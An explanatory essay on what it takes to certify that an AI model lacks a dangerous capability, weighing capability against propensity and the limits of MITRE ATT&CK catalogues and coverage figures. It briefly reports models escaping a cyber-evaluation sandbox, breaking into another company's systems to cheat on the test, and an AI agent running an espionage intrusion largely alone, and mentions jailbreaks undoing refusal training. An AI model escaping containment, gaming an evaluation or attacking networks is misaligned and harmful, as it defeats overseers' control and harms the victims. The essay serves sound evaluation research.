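# Certifying that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability, and what attack catalogues can contribute

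## What it means to say that a model lacks a capability

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could cause or enable severe harm if people used the model without safeguards. Examples include breaking into a well-defended computer network and guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Developers of the most advanced models test for such abilities, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), these tests aim to assess whether a system is approaching or has passed a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability that could enable severe harm, and at which a developer has usually promised stronger protections. When a model does badly enough on the tests, the developer may report a negative finding, which states that the model lacks the capability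 or falls below the threshold.

Cybersecurity testers often choose what to try from an attack catalogue, an organised list of methods that attackers have used in past incidents. The best known is MITRE ATT&CK. Testers can use a catalogue to track which methods they have tried and which they have skipped. How much this helps depends on what it means to find that a model lacks a capability, which the usual wordings leave unclear.

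### Ability, tendency and safeguards

Suppose a user asks a model for an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and gets nothing useful. The user cannot tell from this result whether the model is unable to write one, is able to but refused, or wrote a working exploit that a filter deleted before it reached the user.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capability, which is what a model can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. Safeguards are measures a developer adds to control what users obtain from the model. Some safeguards change the model's propensity, as when a developer trains it to refuse. Others, such as filters, leave the model unchanged and act on its inputs and outputs.

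According to *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, a knowledge score alone overstates risk, because a model may know hazardous facts but refuse to share them. A refusal rate alone can understate risk, because a model may refuse most requests but give usable instructions on the few it answers. *FUSE* therefore scores knowledge, resistance to misuse and the harmfulness of answers separately, without adding the scores together.

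To say that a model lacks a capability is to make a claim about its ability alone. But testers can only infer ability from behaviour, which also depends on the model's tendencies. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that systems with similar capabilities performed differently, in predictable ways, when their propensities differed. This shows that a test score does not measure ability alone. However, the study covered only mild propensities (a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a habit of speaking beyond one's competence), so it does not measure how much a reluctance to hack would lower a hacking score.

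A model can also be dangerous without bad intent. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a well-behaved model may obediently help a malicious user. Its main example is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models undergoing an internal cyber evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The break-in was evidence that the models had the ability to do this, because it worked, and that they had a tendency to do it, because the operators had not intended it.

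For these reasons, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) calls for tests both before and after developers add safeguards. Even if attackers are very unlikely to get around the safeguards, the earlier test helps developers prepare in case they do. A developer who tests only the safeguarded model learns more about the safeguards than about what the model can do without them.

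### Success if the model tried

A model may have an ability that it never shows. Philosophers have long analysed human abilities by considering what a person would do if they tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply this idea to AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* On their account, a model has a capability, roughly, when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the same definition.

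Their running example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If Kevin gets the answers wrong in a badly lit room, he may still have the ability. He may also lack it but get the answers right because he has already seen the same vases with their labels on. A definition of capability has to allow for both failures caused by bad conditions and coincidental successes.

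Harding and Sharadin's full version has three parts. First, a tester defines the task and what counts as success. The second part is the background conditions, meaning everything about the set-up other than the model itself: the wording of the prompt, the settings that govern how the model picks its words, and the software wrapped around it. In a cyber test, these would also include the available hacking tools and the limits on time and computing. Third, the model has the capability if, under *some* set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries, across many instances of the task.

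A model tries to do a task, in a thin sense that doesn't imply a will, when its output is best explained as directed at that task. Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for this. Suppose a model outputs 57 when prompted for 23 plus 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and changing "plus" to "the sum of" should not. A model instructed to reply 57 to everything will fail the test, even though its original answer was correct.

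Testers then discard the outputs on which the model was not trying and judge the rest. A refusal therefore doesn't count as a failed break-in, just as Kevin's declining to look at a vase doesn't count as a failed identification. If a model refuses ninety requests out of a hundred, the verdict rests on the other ten, and Harding and Sharadin warn against confident claims based on so few outputs. Refusal training makes a model much less likely to try harmful tasks, but they argue that, for most capabilities, the model would still succeed if it did try. In support, they cite how easily a little further training undoes refusal training and how often clever prompts get round it.

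Perfect refusal training is a difficult case for this account. Suppose no prompt could get the model to attempt the task. Most people would say that the training had removed the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the problem and suggest counting only actions that are practically available to the model. They treated the case as hypothetical in 2024, and a developer who wanted to rely on it would first have to show that no prompt could get the model to attempt the task, which is itself a negative finding.

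The word that matters most in the definition is "some". To have the capability, a model needs one set of conditions that works. To lack it, every set must fail:

- has the capability: there is a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds when it tries;
- lacks the capability: there is no such set.

The definition excludes prompts that contain the finished exploit, because a model that repeats the prompt is not trying to write an exploit. Without that exclusion, "no such set" would be too demanding. Heavy retraining is also excluded, since Harding and Sharadin count the retrained model as a new one, although they add that if very little retraining brings out a capability, the original model probably had it. Saying that a model lacks a capability is therefore a claim about every reasonable attempt to elicit it, and someone has to decide which attempts are reasonable. The definition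 also covers only the model acting alone. A model that cannot create malware may still enable an inexperienced programmer to create it. Evaluators call this improvement in what the programmer can do uplift, and it has to be measured separately.

### One success against many failures

A tester can show that a model has a capability by finding one set of conditions under which the model displays it, but would have to check every possible set of conditions to show that the model lacks it.

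Software engineers have long faced this problem. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra describes a university machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2 to the power 54 possible multiplications, and although each took only some tens of microseconds, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testers can therefore try only a negligible fraction of the cases, and may miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal "the presence of bugs" but never "their absence".

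The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes two exceptions to the maxim. Testers can try every possible input to a function that accepts only a few, and tests do establish correctness for the inputs tested. Neither exception helps much when an attacker can choose prompts of any wording. Dijkstra's solution was to reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. Harding and Sharadin also leave room for evidence from inside a model, but they stress how opaque models are, and most capability claims rest on tests of behaviour.

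One success can show that a model has a capability, just as one failure can show that a program has a bug. But a right answer on a multiple-choice test may be a guess or a memory of the training data. A model is far less likely to break into a defended network by luck, and where the harm is serious, one success may be all that matters.

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research found the same asymmetry in computer security. His paper *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) starts from the point that anyone can see that a system is insecure by watching it fail, but no observation shows that it is secure. A system with no known flaw might be safe, or nobody may have found the flaw yet. Similarly, a model that has failed every test for a capability so far might lack it, or nobody may have found it yet.

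The title of Herley's paper, however, refers to the claim that something is *insecure*, which no observation can refute. Someone who says that a six-character password will be guessed can always add "eventually". Herley used one at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and even that did not refute the prediction. The same problem applies to sceptics of negative findings about AI. A single success tomorrow would refute "this model lacks the capability", but no observation could refute "this model has a capability that nobody has brought out yet". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is right that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden capability exists.

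Herley's remedy is to name a time interval and the conditions under which the claim would be false. A vague condition such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" does not help, because it can be interpreted to fit any outcome.

### When failure is evidence

Failed tests still have some value. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo argues in *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence* (2004) that a result indicates the absence of an error if the test would very probably have detected the error if it were present, and did not. She states the requirement more strictly in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025), where data count as evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has survived a test of that kind.

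Mayo works with the error rates of tests and distrusts the Bayesian habit of starting from a prior probability, but a Bayesian calculation leads to the same conclusion here. Suppose an evaluator thinks, before testing, that there is a 30% chance that a model has some capability. Suppose also that the tests would expose the capability nine times in ten if it were there, and that a model without it always fails. The probability that the model has the capability but fails anyway is 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, and the probability that it lacks the capability and fails is 0.70. If the model fails, the chance that it has the capability is therefore 0.03 ÷ 0.73, or about 4%. If the tests would expose the capability only one time in five, the chance after a failure is 0.24 ÷ 0.94, or about 26%, which is only slightly below the original 30%.

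So how strongly a failure suggests that the model lacks a capability depends on how likely the tests were to detect that capability if it were present. The number of failures alone is not enough to determine this. Ten weak tests would together be nearly as informative as the strong test if their misses were independent. But if all ten share one poor prompt, they may all miss for the same reason, and ten failures are then little more evidence than one. Trivial faults also make detection less likely. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable output, ambiguous wording and errors in reading the model's answer, and treats a single failed item as an observation that is not yet enough for a diagnosis.

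*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current tests were in general "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability", and called for research on rare or suppressed capabilities that are hard to bring out in a laboratory. This judgement describes the field as a whole in mid-2025, and a particular test for a particular capability might do much better.

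### Three strengths of negative claim

Imagine that a developer gives a model forty network break-in exercises and it completes none. At least three different statements might follow.

The claim *the model failed these tests* only describes what happened, and accurate logs are enough to establish it. It would be true even of a very capable model if the tests were broken.

A developer can claim that *the model is below this threshold, for this kind of attacker, over this period*. This is a prediction that could turn out wrong, as Herley asks for, but it needs much more support. Someone has to set the threshold, and *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) says one way is to compare against what threat actors can already do. Someone also has to describe the danger. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* does this with risk models that each name an attacker,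 a route to harm and a target. Finally, the tests have to stand in for the real activity, because, as Google DeepMind's document notes, nobody can let an amateur try to build a bioweapon with AI as an experiment. Evaluators may instead use a proxy task such as a multiple-choice test about synthesising a pathogen.

A statement that a model lacks a capability should specify the attacker, because attackers start with different resources. CSIS pictures each attacker as already having some rungs of a ladder, such as money, skill, access and equipment, with the model adding some of the missing ones. The same model may take a state laboratory all the way and leave a novice far short. The statement should also specify the exact outcome. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people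 who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the multistage work itself. The trial supports the claim that mid-2025 models gave novices no significant help with laboratory work, but not the broader claim that AI does not help people make viruses. Finally, the statement should specify a period, because people keep finding new ways to prompt and equip a model after its release. A finding about what attackers can get out of a model therefore becomes outdated even when the model stays the same.

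The claim that a model cannot do something at all covers every attempt that anyone might ever make, with no limit on the attacker, budget or date. Failed tests can make this claim more probable, but no number of them can prove it. People who assert it safely have grounds other than tests. For example, a model may explain uranium enrichment, but it cannot supply centrifuges or fissile material. This applies Dijkstra's reasoning from structure to the physical world. Computer intrusion provides no such grounds, because the whole operation can take place online, where a model with a terminal and a network connection can act directly.

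## How attack catalogues are compiled and what they leave out

When testers choose attacks from a catalogue, their chance of exposing a capability depends partly on which attacks it contains. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, produces the ATT&CK catalogue. In *MITRE ATT&CK*, Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) explain how MITRE's staff built it and decide what to include.

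ATT&CK grew out of exercises that MITRE ran on part of its own network, in a research environment set up in 2010. One team imitated known attackers and another tried to detect them. The teams needed a shared list of what real attackers do, both to plan the attacks and to score how well the defenders detected documented behaviour. The first list, from 2013, covered only Windows networks. MITRE published it in May 2015 and has since added other systems, with separate lists for mobile devices and industrial control systems. The main list, Enterprise, covers company networks and cloud services.

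### Tactics, techniques and procedures

ATT&CK is organized as a table, or matrix. Each column is a tactic, the attacker's aim at one stage, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. The column lists techniques, the general methods of achieving that aim, and many techniques are divided into narrower sub-techniques. MITRE also gives examples of procedures, the specific ways particular attackers have carried out a technique.

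Strom and colleagues illustrate the levels with password theft. The tactic is Credential Access. One technique is OS Credential Dumping, which means copying the login details that an operating system holds. One sub-technique is to copy them from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. A procedure would be the hacking group APT28 using PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to insert code into that process and read its memory. This procedure draws on three entries in the catalogue, for PowerShell, process injection and LSASS memory.

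A test can only exercise specific procedures for a technique, so a model that fails to copy passwords with PowerShell might still manage it with another tool. Strom and colleagues tell defenders not to expect to cover every procedure, since often nobody can know them all in advance. The same applies to people testing models.

### From incident report to entry

Strom and colleagues say in the 2020 revision of their document that entries come largely from public reports of incidents involving advanced hacking groups. They accepted four grades of evidence. The strongest was a public report that attackers had used the method, followed by private reports of attackers using a publicly known method, and then circumstantial signs of use. The weakest was published research by red teams, who attack a network with its owner's permission, without any reports that attackers had used the method. MITRE's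 staff could include such a method if they thought attackers were likely to adopt it.

The rule is now stricter. MITRE's *Contribute*, a page on suggesting entries, excludes hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations and methods that only red teams have used. This makes ATT&CK more purely a record of what attackers have already done.

Suggestions come from analysts who track hacking groups, from defenders who see attacks as they happen, and from red teams, who know how the methods work. A contributor has to describe the behaviour, show that real attackers have used it, name the closest existing entry and explain the difference. MITRE's staff then judge whether the source is reliable, for example by checking whether other sources agree with it. They do not accept leaked or classified material as the basis for threat intelligence. Many suggestions become extra evidence for an existing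 entry. Updates come out about every six months.

A technique can take about a year to get from a published report into a catalogue release, as an entry on invisible characters shows. Unicode, the standard that gives every text character a number, sets some numbers aside for private use, and software usually displays these characters as blanks. Attackers can use them to hide code in what looks like empty space. In April 2025 the researcher Rodel Mendrez reported a new evasion technique in a phishing kit, and in May Charlie Eriksen described malware that arrived through Google Calendar invitations. More reports followed in June and October. The entry, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces it, cites these reports with a retrieval date of 21 April 2026, one week before that spring's release. Attackers were using such tricks before anyone wrote about them, so the delay from first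 use was longer still.

MITRE's staff also have to decide whether a method is distinct enough for its own entry. They compare its aim, how it works, who uses it, what it requires, and how defenders can detect or prevent it. Strom and colleagues work through two cases:

- **Process injection** means running malicious code inside a legitimate program that is already running. It has its own entry, because many groups use it and its core behaviour differs from that of related methods. Its variants became sub-techniques.
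- **SQL injection** means sending database commands through a badly secured web page so that the database runs them. It is very common, but it has no entry of its own. Defenders detect and prevent its variants in much the same way, so MITRE treats it as a detail of a broader technique, Exploit Public-Facing Application.

These decisions make sense for defenders, but a tester might divide the attacks differently. Running a ready-made SQL injection tool against an old website is easy, while finding an unknown flaw in well-written software can take an expert months. Both can fall under the same technique, Exploit Public-Facing Application. A model's success or failure at that technique therefore means little unless the tester says which flaw the model had to exploit and in which software.

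### The kill chain and ATLAS

Howard (2024) begins a podcast on the history of ATT&CK with a paper from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which Howard dates to 2010. The paper introduced the kill chain, which divides an intrusion into seven stages: studying the target, preparing a weapon, delivering it, exploiting a flaw, installing malware, setting up remote control, and acting on the final goal. An attacker has to complete every stage, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them.

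The kill chain lists the stages of an attack but not the methods an attacker might use to complete each one. Exploit databases hold individual pieces of attack code, with little information about when an attacker would use them. Strom and colleagues place ATT&CK between these extremes. Someone testing a model can use the kill chain to see what a complete attack involves and ATT&CK to find things to try at each stage. Neither shows whether a model that can manage the separate steps could also combine them.

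MITRE publishes a second catalogue, *ATLAS* (2020), which has a similar layout and covers attacks on AI systems. Its July 2026 release has 16 tactics, most of them adapted from ATT&CK, but two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to AI. For example, attackers might poison a model's training data or train a copy of the model to practise on.

ATLAS lists ways to attack a model, not attacks that a model can carry out. A well-protected model might still be very good at hacking. Tests based on ATLAS can therefore help a developer secure a model, but they cannot support a finding that the model lacks offensive capabilities.

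Unlike ATT&CK, ATLAS labels each technique Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. For instance, searching conference papers for details of a victim's AI system is labelled Feasible, collecting public datasets is labelled Demonstrated, and the broader technique of acquiring public AI artefacts is labelled Realized. As the labels suggest, a catalogue can include methods before attackers use them, provided that it marks them as such, though MITRE has chosen not to do this in ATT&CK.

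### What the version history shows

The Enterprise list has grown considerably since 2015, though not steadily:

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | 9 | 96 | none |
| July 2016 | 10 | 121 | none |
| April 2018 (v2) | 11 | 219 | none |
| July 2020 (v7) | 12 | 156 | 272 |
| October 2020 (v8) | 14 | 177 | 348 |
| October 2025 (v18) | 14 | 216 | 475 |
| April 2026 (v19) | 15 | 222 | 475 |
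| October 2026 (v20) | 15 | 227 | 479 |

Much of the early growth came from adding new techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2016) reports 25 more techniques than in the first release, and its *Updates* (2018) reports a later rise from 188 to 219 in a single release. But some of the early change was reorganisation, as when MITRE split one technique for exploiting software flaws into six.

In July 2020 the number of techniques in MITRE's catalogue fell from 266 to 156 because MITRE had moved many narrow techniques under broader ones as sub-techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2020) lists well over a hundred entries as new and gives a reason for each. Most are existing techniques that became sub-techniques, parts of older entries that now stand alone, or new headings that group similar methods. Only one has the explanation "New technique based on contribution".

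Tactics change in the same way. In October 2020, MITRE added two, Reconnaissance and Resource Development, to replace a separate list of what attackers do before an intrusion, according to its *Updates* (2020). MITRE's *Updates* (2025) still listed 14 tactics. MITRE then split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, which brought the total to 15, according to its *Updates* (2026). In the same release, it turned nine techniques on the industrial list into sub-techniques.

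The totals therefore cannot show how complete the catalogue is, because they depend on how finely MITRE divides attacks as well as on how many it knows. For the same reason, the small increase in October 2026, of five techniques and four sub-techniques, does not show that the list is nearly finished.

Some of the additions do show that earlier versions were incomplete. Until 2019 the tactics mostly described the theft of information, and none covered attacks that destroy data or disrupt systems. MITRE then added a tactic for such attacks, called Impact, in response to ransomware, disk-wiping attacks and other incidents. A tester who worked through every technique in the 2018 version would not have learned whether a model could carry out this kind of attack, even though attackers were already doing so.

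MITRE has also brought back techniques it had dropped. In October 2025 it restored one for mobile devices that had last appeared in version 6. Another, last seen in version 11, returned in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). So the removal of a technique is weak evidence that attackers can no longer use it.

### What MITRE claims for ATT&CK

MITRE does not claim that ATT&CK is complete. Strom and colleagues write that it is "not an exhaustive enumeration of attack vectors against software", and they refer readers who want a fuller list to two other MITRE projects, CAPEC and CWE. They also say that ATT&CK is not a checklist and that covering every technique in it is unrealistic. When MITRE (2026) announced an advisory council for the project, it described ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations", which is a claim about where the entries come from.

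A list of known attacks suits the defenders it was made for, because they have limited time and money and it makes sense for them to prepare first for what attackers have already done. The same list is not enough to show that a model has no dangerous offensive capability, because the model may be capable of attacks that are missing from the list.

### How attacks go unrecorded

An attack gets its own entry only if someone tries it, someone else notices it, a report reaches MITRE, and MITRE's staff judge the method distinct. An attack can be left out at any of these steps.

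Some kinds of system have little recorded history of attacks. Strom and colleagues give building control systems as a possible example. A catalogue for these might have to rely heavily on theory and red-team work, and they say it would not count as an ATT&CK model. A lack of recorded attacks does not show that a type of system is hard to attack, because attackers may have had no reason to try, or nobody may have been watching.

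Attackers also try not to be noticed, and an intrusion cannot be catalogued while it remains hidden. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) cites a US government warning about a group called Volt Typhoon, which kept undetected access to critical infrastructure for more than five years by using legitimate tools already on the victims' systems.

Rahi and colleagues also argue that the early stages of attacks are under-recorded. They collected 1,214 records of techniques that ATT&CK links to 44 hacking groups, malware families and campaigns known to have targeted healthcare. The records include 21 reconnaissance techniques, which attackers use to study a target before breaking in. By the study's definitions, none of the 21 had links to more than two of the 44. The researchers argue that this is because attackers' earliest moves leave the fewest traces and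 lead to the fewest published reports.

This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. ATT&CK's main list had no reconnaissance tactic until October 2020, so analysts who documented a group before then had no such entries to link it to. That late addition is unlikely to be the whole reason, because Resource Development joined the list in the same release, and one of its techniques, obtaining a ready-made hacking tool, is linked to at least 14 of the 44. An investigator may find such a tool on the victim's computer months later, but an attacker who reads staff profiles on a public website may leave nothing behind.

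The study's figures for change over time need more caution. The share of techniques used to gain initial access falls from 9% in 2017 to zero in 2024, which probably reflects how people compiled and dated the records more than what attackers did. Nobody can break into a network without gaining access to it somehow, and the study dates techniques by when ATT&CK documented the attackers who used them, which may be long after the attacks. Rahi and colleagues interpret the fall as part of a shift towards stealth, but acknowledge that missing reports could also produce it.

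According to Strom and colleagues, the "vast majority" of discovered incidents never become public. There are fewer public reports of advanced groups attacking Linux and Mac systems than Windows, and in October 2020 MITRE noted that accounts of attacks on many newer routers and switches were sparse. These gaps partly reflect where security companies look and what they choose to publish.

Finally, if MITRE's staff decide that a new method is a variant of something already listed, they add it to the existing entry as an example, as they did with SQL injection. A tester who tries only one example from each entry may therefore miss it.

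Attacks are more likely to go unrecorded if they are quiet or recent, or if they involve systems that few people monitor, so a catalogue is not a random sample of attacks. Adding more tests from the same catalogue does not correct this bias, because they all share its gaps.

### Attacks that were not worth a person's time

Even if people noticed and reported every attack, the catalogue would still leave out methods that human attackers had never found worthwhile. Strom and colleagues say that the catalogue's link to real incidents helps exclude theoretical techniques "unlikely to be seen due to difficulty of use or low utility". But difficulty and utility depend on who is attacking. A method that wastes a skilled person's time might be worthwhile for a machine that works quickly, costs little and can run many copies of itself.

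For example, a method might succeed once in 10,000 attempts, with each attempt taking a skilled person an hour. One success would take about 10,000 hours on average, or five years of full-time work, so an attacker would probably do something else. If a model needed one minute per attempt and 100 copies ran at once, the same number of attempts would take 100 minutes.

Automation has already changed which attacks are practical. Strom and colleagues note that attackers are unlikely to carry out SQL injection by hand, because software can do it for them. But thousands of attempts may set off alarms or get an attacker blocked, and some methods would fail at any speed. The example shows how a method could be missing from the record yet useful to a model, but not how many such methods exist.

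*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It recorded 13,873 observations of attack techniques, and every one fitted an existing ATT&CK entry. This is limited evidence that attackers with AI were still using familiar methods. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to match their activity to ATT&CK, which made a good fit more likely, and broad entries can cover many variations of a technique.

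According to Guru and colleagues, the catalogue had no entry for a model that links the stages of an attack and decides for itself what to do next. Their main example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers used 30 techniques, fewer than some accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk. The campaign stood out because an AI agent scanned networks, exploited a flaw, collected passwords and moved between systems largely on its own, while people set the strategy and directed the final removal of data. A list of the techniques would not have distinguished this campaign from much less dangerous activity.

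MITRE has begun to add attackers' use of AI to its catalogue. The April 2026 release included techniques called Generate Content and Query Public AI Services, according to the security company SCYTHE. The October release added more, along with an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Under its rule, MITRE adds such entries only after attacks have happened. Defenders can often tolerate that delay, but it is a harder problem for a developer assessing a new model before release, because some methods may become worthwhile only once attackers have that model, and no record of past incidents can include them.

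## What covering a technique shows, and whether coverage carries over to general-purpose models

Coverage is the share of a defined list of items that a set of tests has exercised, so the same tests can give different figures depending on the list. Suppose testers give a model one exercise for each of 100 ATT&CK techniques. The October 2026 Enterprise list has 227 techniques, so coverage is 100 ÷ 227, or 44%. If the testers first strike out 60 techniques as irrelevant, coverage rises to 100 ÷ 167, or 60%. If they count sub-techniques instead, and each exercise falls under a different one, it drops to 100 ÷ 479, or 21%.

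Testers also have to decide whether one attempt at one procedure counts as trying an item, or whether they need several. Security companies have faced the same choices for years, because they advertise how much of ATT&CK their products can detect. A product covers a technique if it can detect it, while a model test covers a technique once testers have tried it, whatever the result. But in both cases, people generalize from one or two procedures to the whole technique.

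### Coverage in security products

Endpoint detection software watches individual computers for signs of attack. MITRE began testing these products in 2018, and *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses the first four rounds of tests. For each round, MITRE chose one or two hacking groups and recreated their typical attacks in a controlled network where vendors had already installed their products. MITRE's staff ran the attacks step by step, labelled each step with a technique, and recorded what each product detected.

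| Round | Companies | Attack steps | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT3 (2018) | 12 | 136 | 51 |
| APT29 (2019) | 21 | 134 | 53 |
| Carbanak and FIN7 (2020) | 29 | 174 | 46 |
| Wizard Spider and Sandworm (2022) | 30 | 109 | 46 |

The results separate several levels of detection. At the lowest, a product logs the activity without flagging it as malicious. At the highest, it raises an alarm that identifies the attacker's aim and method. MITRE publishes these results without interpreting them, so companies can pick the fraction that suits them. CrowdStrike claimed 100% coverage of the 20 steps in the 2020 round, but Shen and colleagues point out that its product missed 22 of the 174 substeps within those steps and raised no alarm for another 88. Its coverage was therefore 100% of steps, 87% of substeps if a log entry is enough, and 37% of substeps if only an alarm counts.

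Shen and colleagues conclude that techniques are too coarse a unit for measuring coverage, because attackers can carry out the same technique through completely different procedures that call for different kinds of detection. One example is Archive Collected Data, in which attackers compress or encrypt stolen files before sending them out. This technique was visible to every product that MITRE tested in the 2020 round, but to only one of 30 in the 2022 round. Average visibility across techniques was about 80% in both rounds, so the products had not become worse in general.

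Results can vary even when the attacker uses the same tool. In the 2020 round, AhnLab's product raised alarms for some files that PowerShell downloaded, but detected nothing when PowerShell downloaded others from the same address.

*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) compares three commercial sets of detection rules from October 2022 with the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK. A detection rule is a search pattern that makes a product raise an alert, and companies tag each rule with the techniques it is meant to catch. Carbon Black had rules for 105 techniques (55%), Splunk for 100 (52%) and Elastic for 92 (48%).

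These figures include rules that analysts would probably look at last. Splunk and Elastic give their rules risk scores, and when the researchers kept only high-scoring rules, coverage fell to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic. The figures also count each covered technique once, no matter how many rules it has. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, while roughly a tenth of the techniques in each set had a single rule.

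Low coverage can be sensible. All three products lacked rules for the same 53 techniques. The researchers judged that known detection methods work poorly for 21 of these, often because they would set off too many false alarms. Another 13 involve systems other than the computers the products monitor. Adding rules for these techniques would raise a product's coverage but might make the product worse. AI testers could similarly inflate their coverage figures by adding exercises that no model would ever pass or that have little to do with the harm in question.

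People also disagree about which technique they are looking at. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as particular pieces of malware, for which at least two of the products had dedicated rules. No two products shared a technique label for 19 of these threats, and the labels matched completely for only one. In one case, Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for suspicious use of nslookup, a program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic's label implied that the attacker wanted to control the computer, while Splunk's implied that the attacker wanted to steal data, and both readings are reasonable.

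The problem comes partly from the catalogue's design. Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, note that related techniques often rely on the same basic operations, so a single action seen alone may fit several of them. They had language models identify the technique behind each of 347 attack tests on Linux from records of what the computer did. The best model they ran on their own machines had the right technique among its first five guesses in 67% of tests, and a leading cloud model did 24 to 28 percentage points better. One procedure can also involve several techniques, as APT28's password theft with PowerShell did. Two laboratories could therefore run the same exercises on the same model and report different coverage.

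MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that the biggest misconception they encounter is that ATT&CK lists every attack technique. A cyber-risk assessment company told the researchers its customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". The equivalent mistake for a negative finding would be to read "the model failed at 90% of techniques tested" as a 90% chance that it cannot carry out an attack.

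### One technique, several procedures

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can steal passwords from a computer it has already broken into, a technique listed in ATT&CK as OS Credential Dumping. They try one procedure, the model fails, and they mark the technique as covered. The table shows invented results for what they might have found if they had tried four procedures.

| Procedure | Did the testers try it? | Could the model do it? |
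|---|---|---|
| Run a well-known password-stealing tool on a Windows computer | yes | no |
| Copy the login program's memory with software already on the computer | no | yes |
| Read the stored passwords on a Linux server | no | yes |
| Copy the database that holds every account in the company | no | no |

Suppose a technique has four procedures and testers try only one. The model fails, perhaps only because antivirus software deleted the tool, and the testers conclude that it can't perform the technique. Their coverage is one out of one if they count techniques, but one out of four if they count procedures. The model could have carried out two of the three procedures they didn't try, so their conclusion would be wrong even though their log was accurate.

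Counting procedures instead of techniques would expose the gap in this example, but only because the table has four rows. In practice, nobody knows how many procedures to list. Virkud and colleagues say the number behind a technique may be unlimited, and they warn against using the procedures in ATT&CK as the list, since MITRE includes only verified ones. Testers must therefore choose between covering a finite list of techniques that are too broad and testing procedures, which are specific enough but can't be fully listed.

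Which procedures testers choose also matters more than how many they test. To support a negative finding, they would do best to start with the procedure the model is most likely to manage, because a model that fails at the easiest one will probably fail at harder ones too. But it is hard to know which procedure is easiest for a model. Running a ready-made tool might be easier for a person than writing a new one, but harder for a model that writes code well.

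### Coverage of program code

Software engineers have relied on coverage for decades, and in their field it has a much firmer basis. Suppose a bus company charges 10 for a ticket, or 5 for students and for anyone aged 18 or under. A programmer writes:

```
1  def fare(age, student):
2      price = 10
3      if age < 18 or student:
4          price = 5
5      return price
```

*Statement coverage* is the share of the program's statements that the tests run. A single test, with a 12-year-old who is not a student, runs every line, so its coverage is 100%. But a test can run a line without revealing a mistake in it. If line 2 wrongly set the price to 100, this test would still pass, because line 4 replaces the price with 5.

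*Branch coverage*, also called decision coverage, is the share of the program's possible decision outcomes that the tests produce. Line 3 can be true or false, so engineers need a second test, say a 40-year-old who is not a student. This test would catch the mistake in line 2. However, neither test involves a student, so both would miss a mistake in how the program handles students.

*Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, also requires tests that show each condition changing the outcome on its own. Line 3 has two conditions, age and student status, and adding a test with a 40-year-old student is enough to cover both. The first two tests differ only in age, the last two differ only in student status, and each pair gives two different fares. The aviation standard DO-178B requires MC/DC for the most critical aircraft software. In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision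 Coverage*, Hayhurst sets out a five-step process that a certification authority can use to check a developer's claim to have achieved MC/DC.

The program passes all three tests with 100% coverage by every measure, but it has a bug. Line 3 should say "18 or under" but says "under 18", so an 18-year-old who is not a student pays full fare. The tests missed this because none of them used that age. Coverage also can't reveal something the programmer forgot to write. If the company also lets pensioners travel free, the program has no line for that rule, so the list of items to cover doesn't include it.

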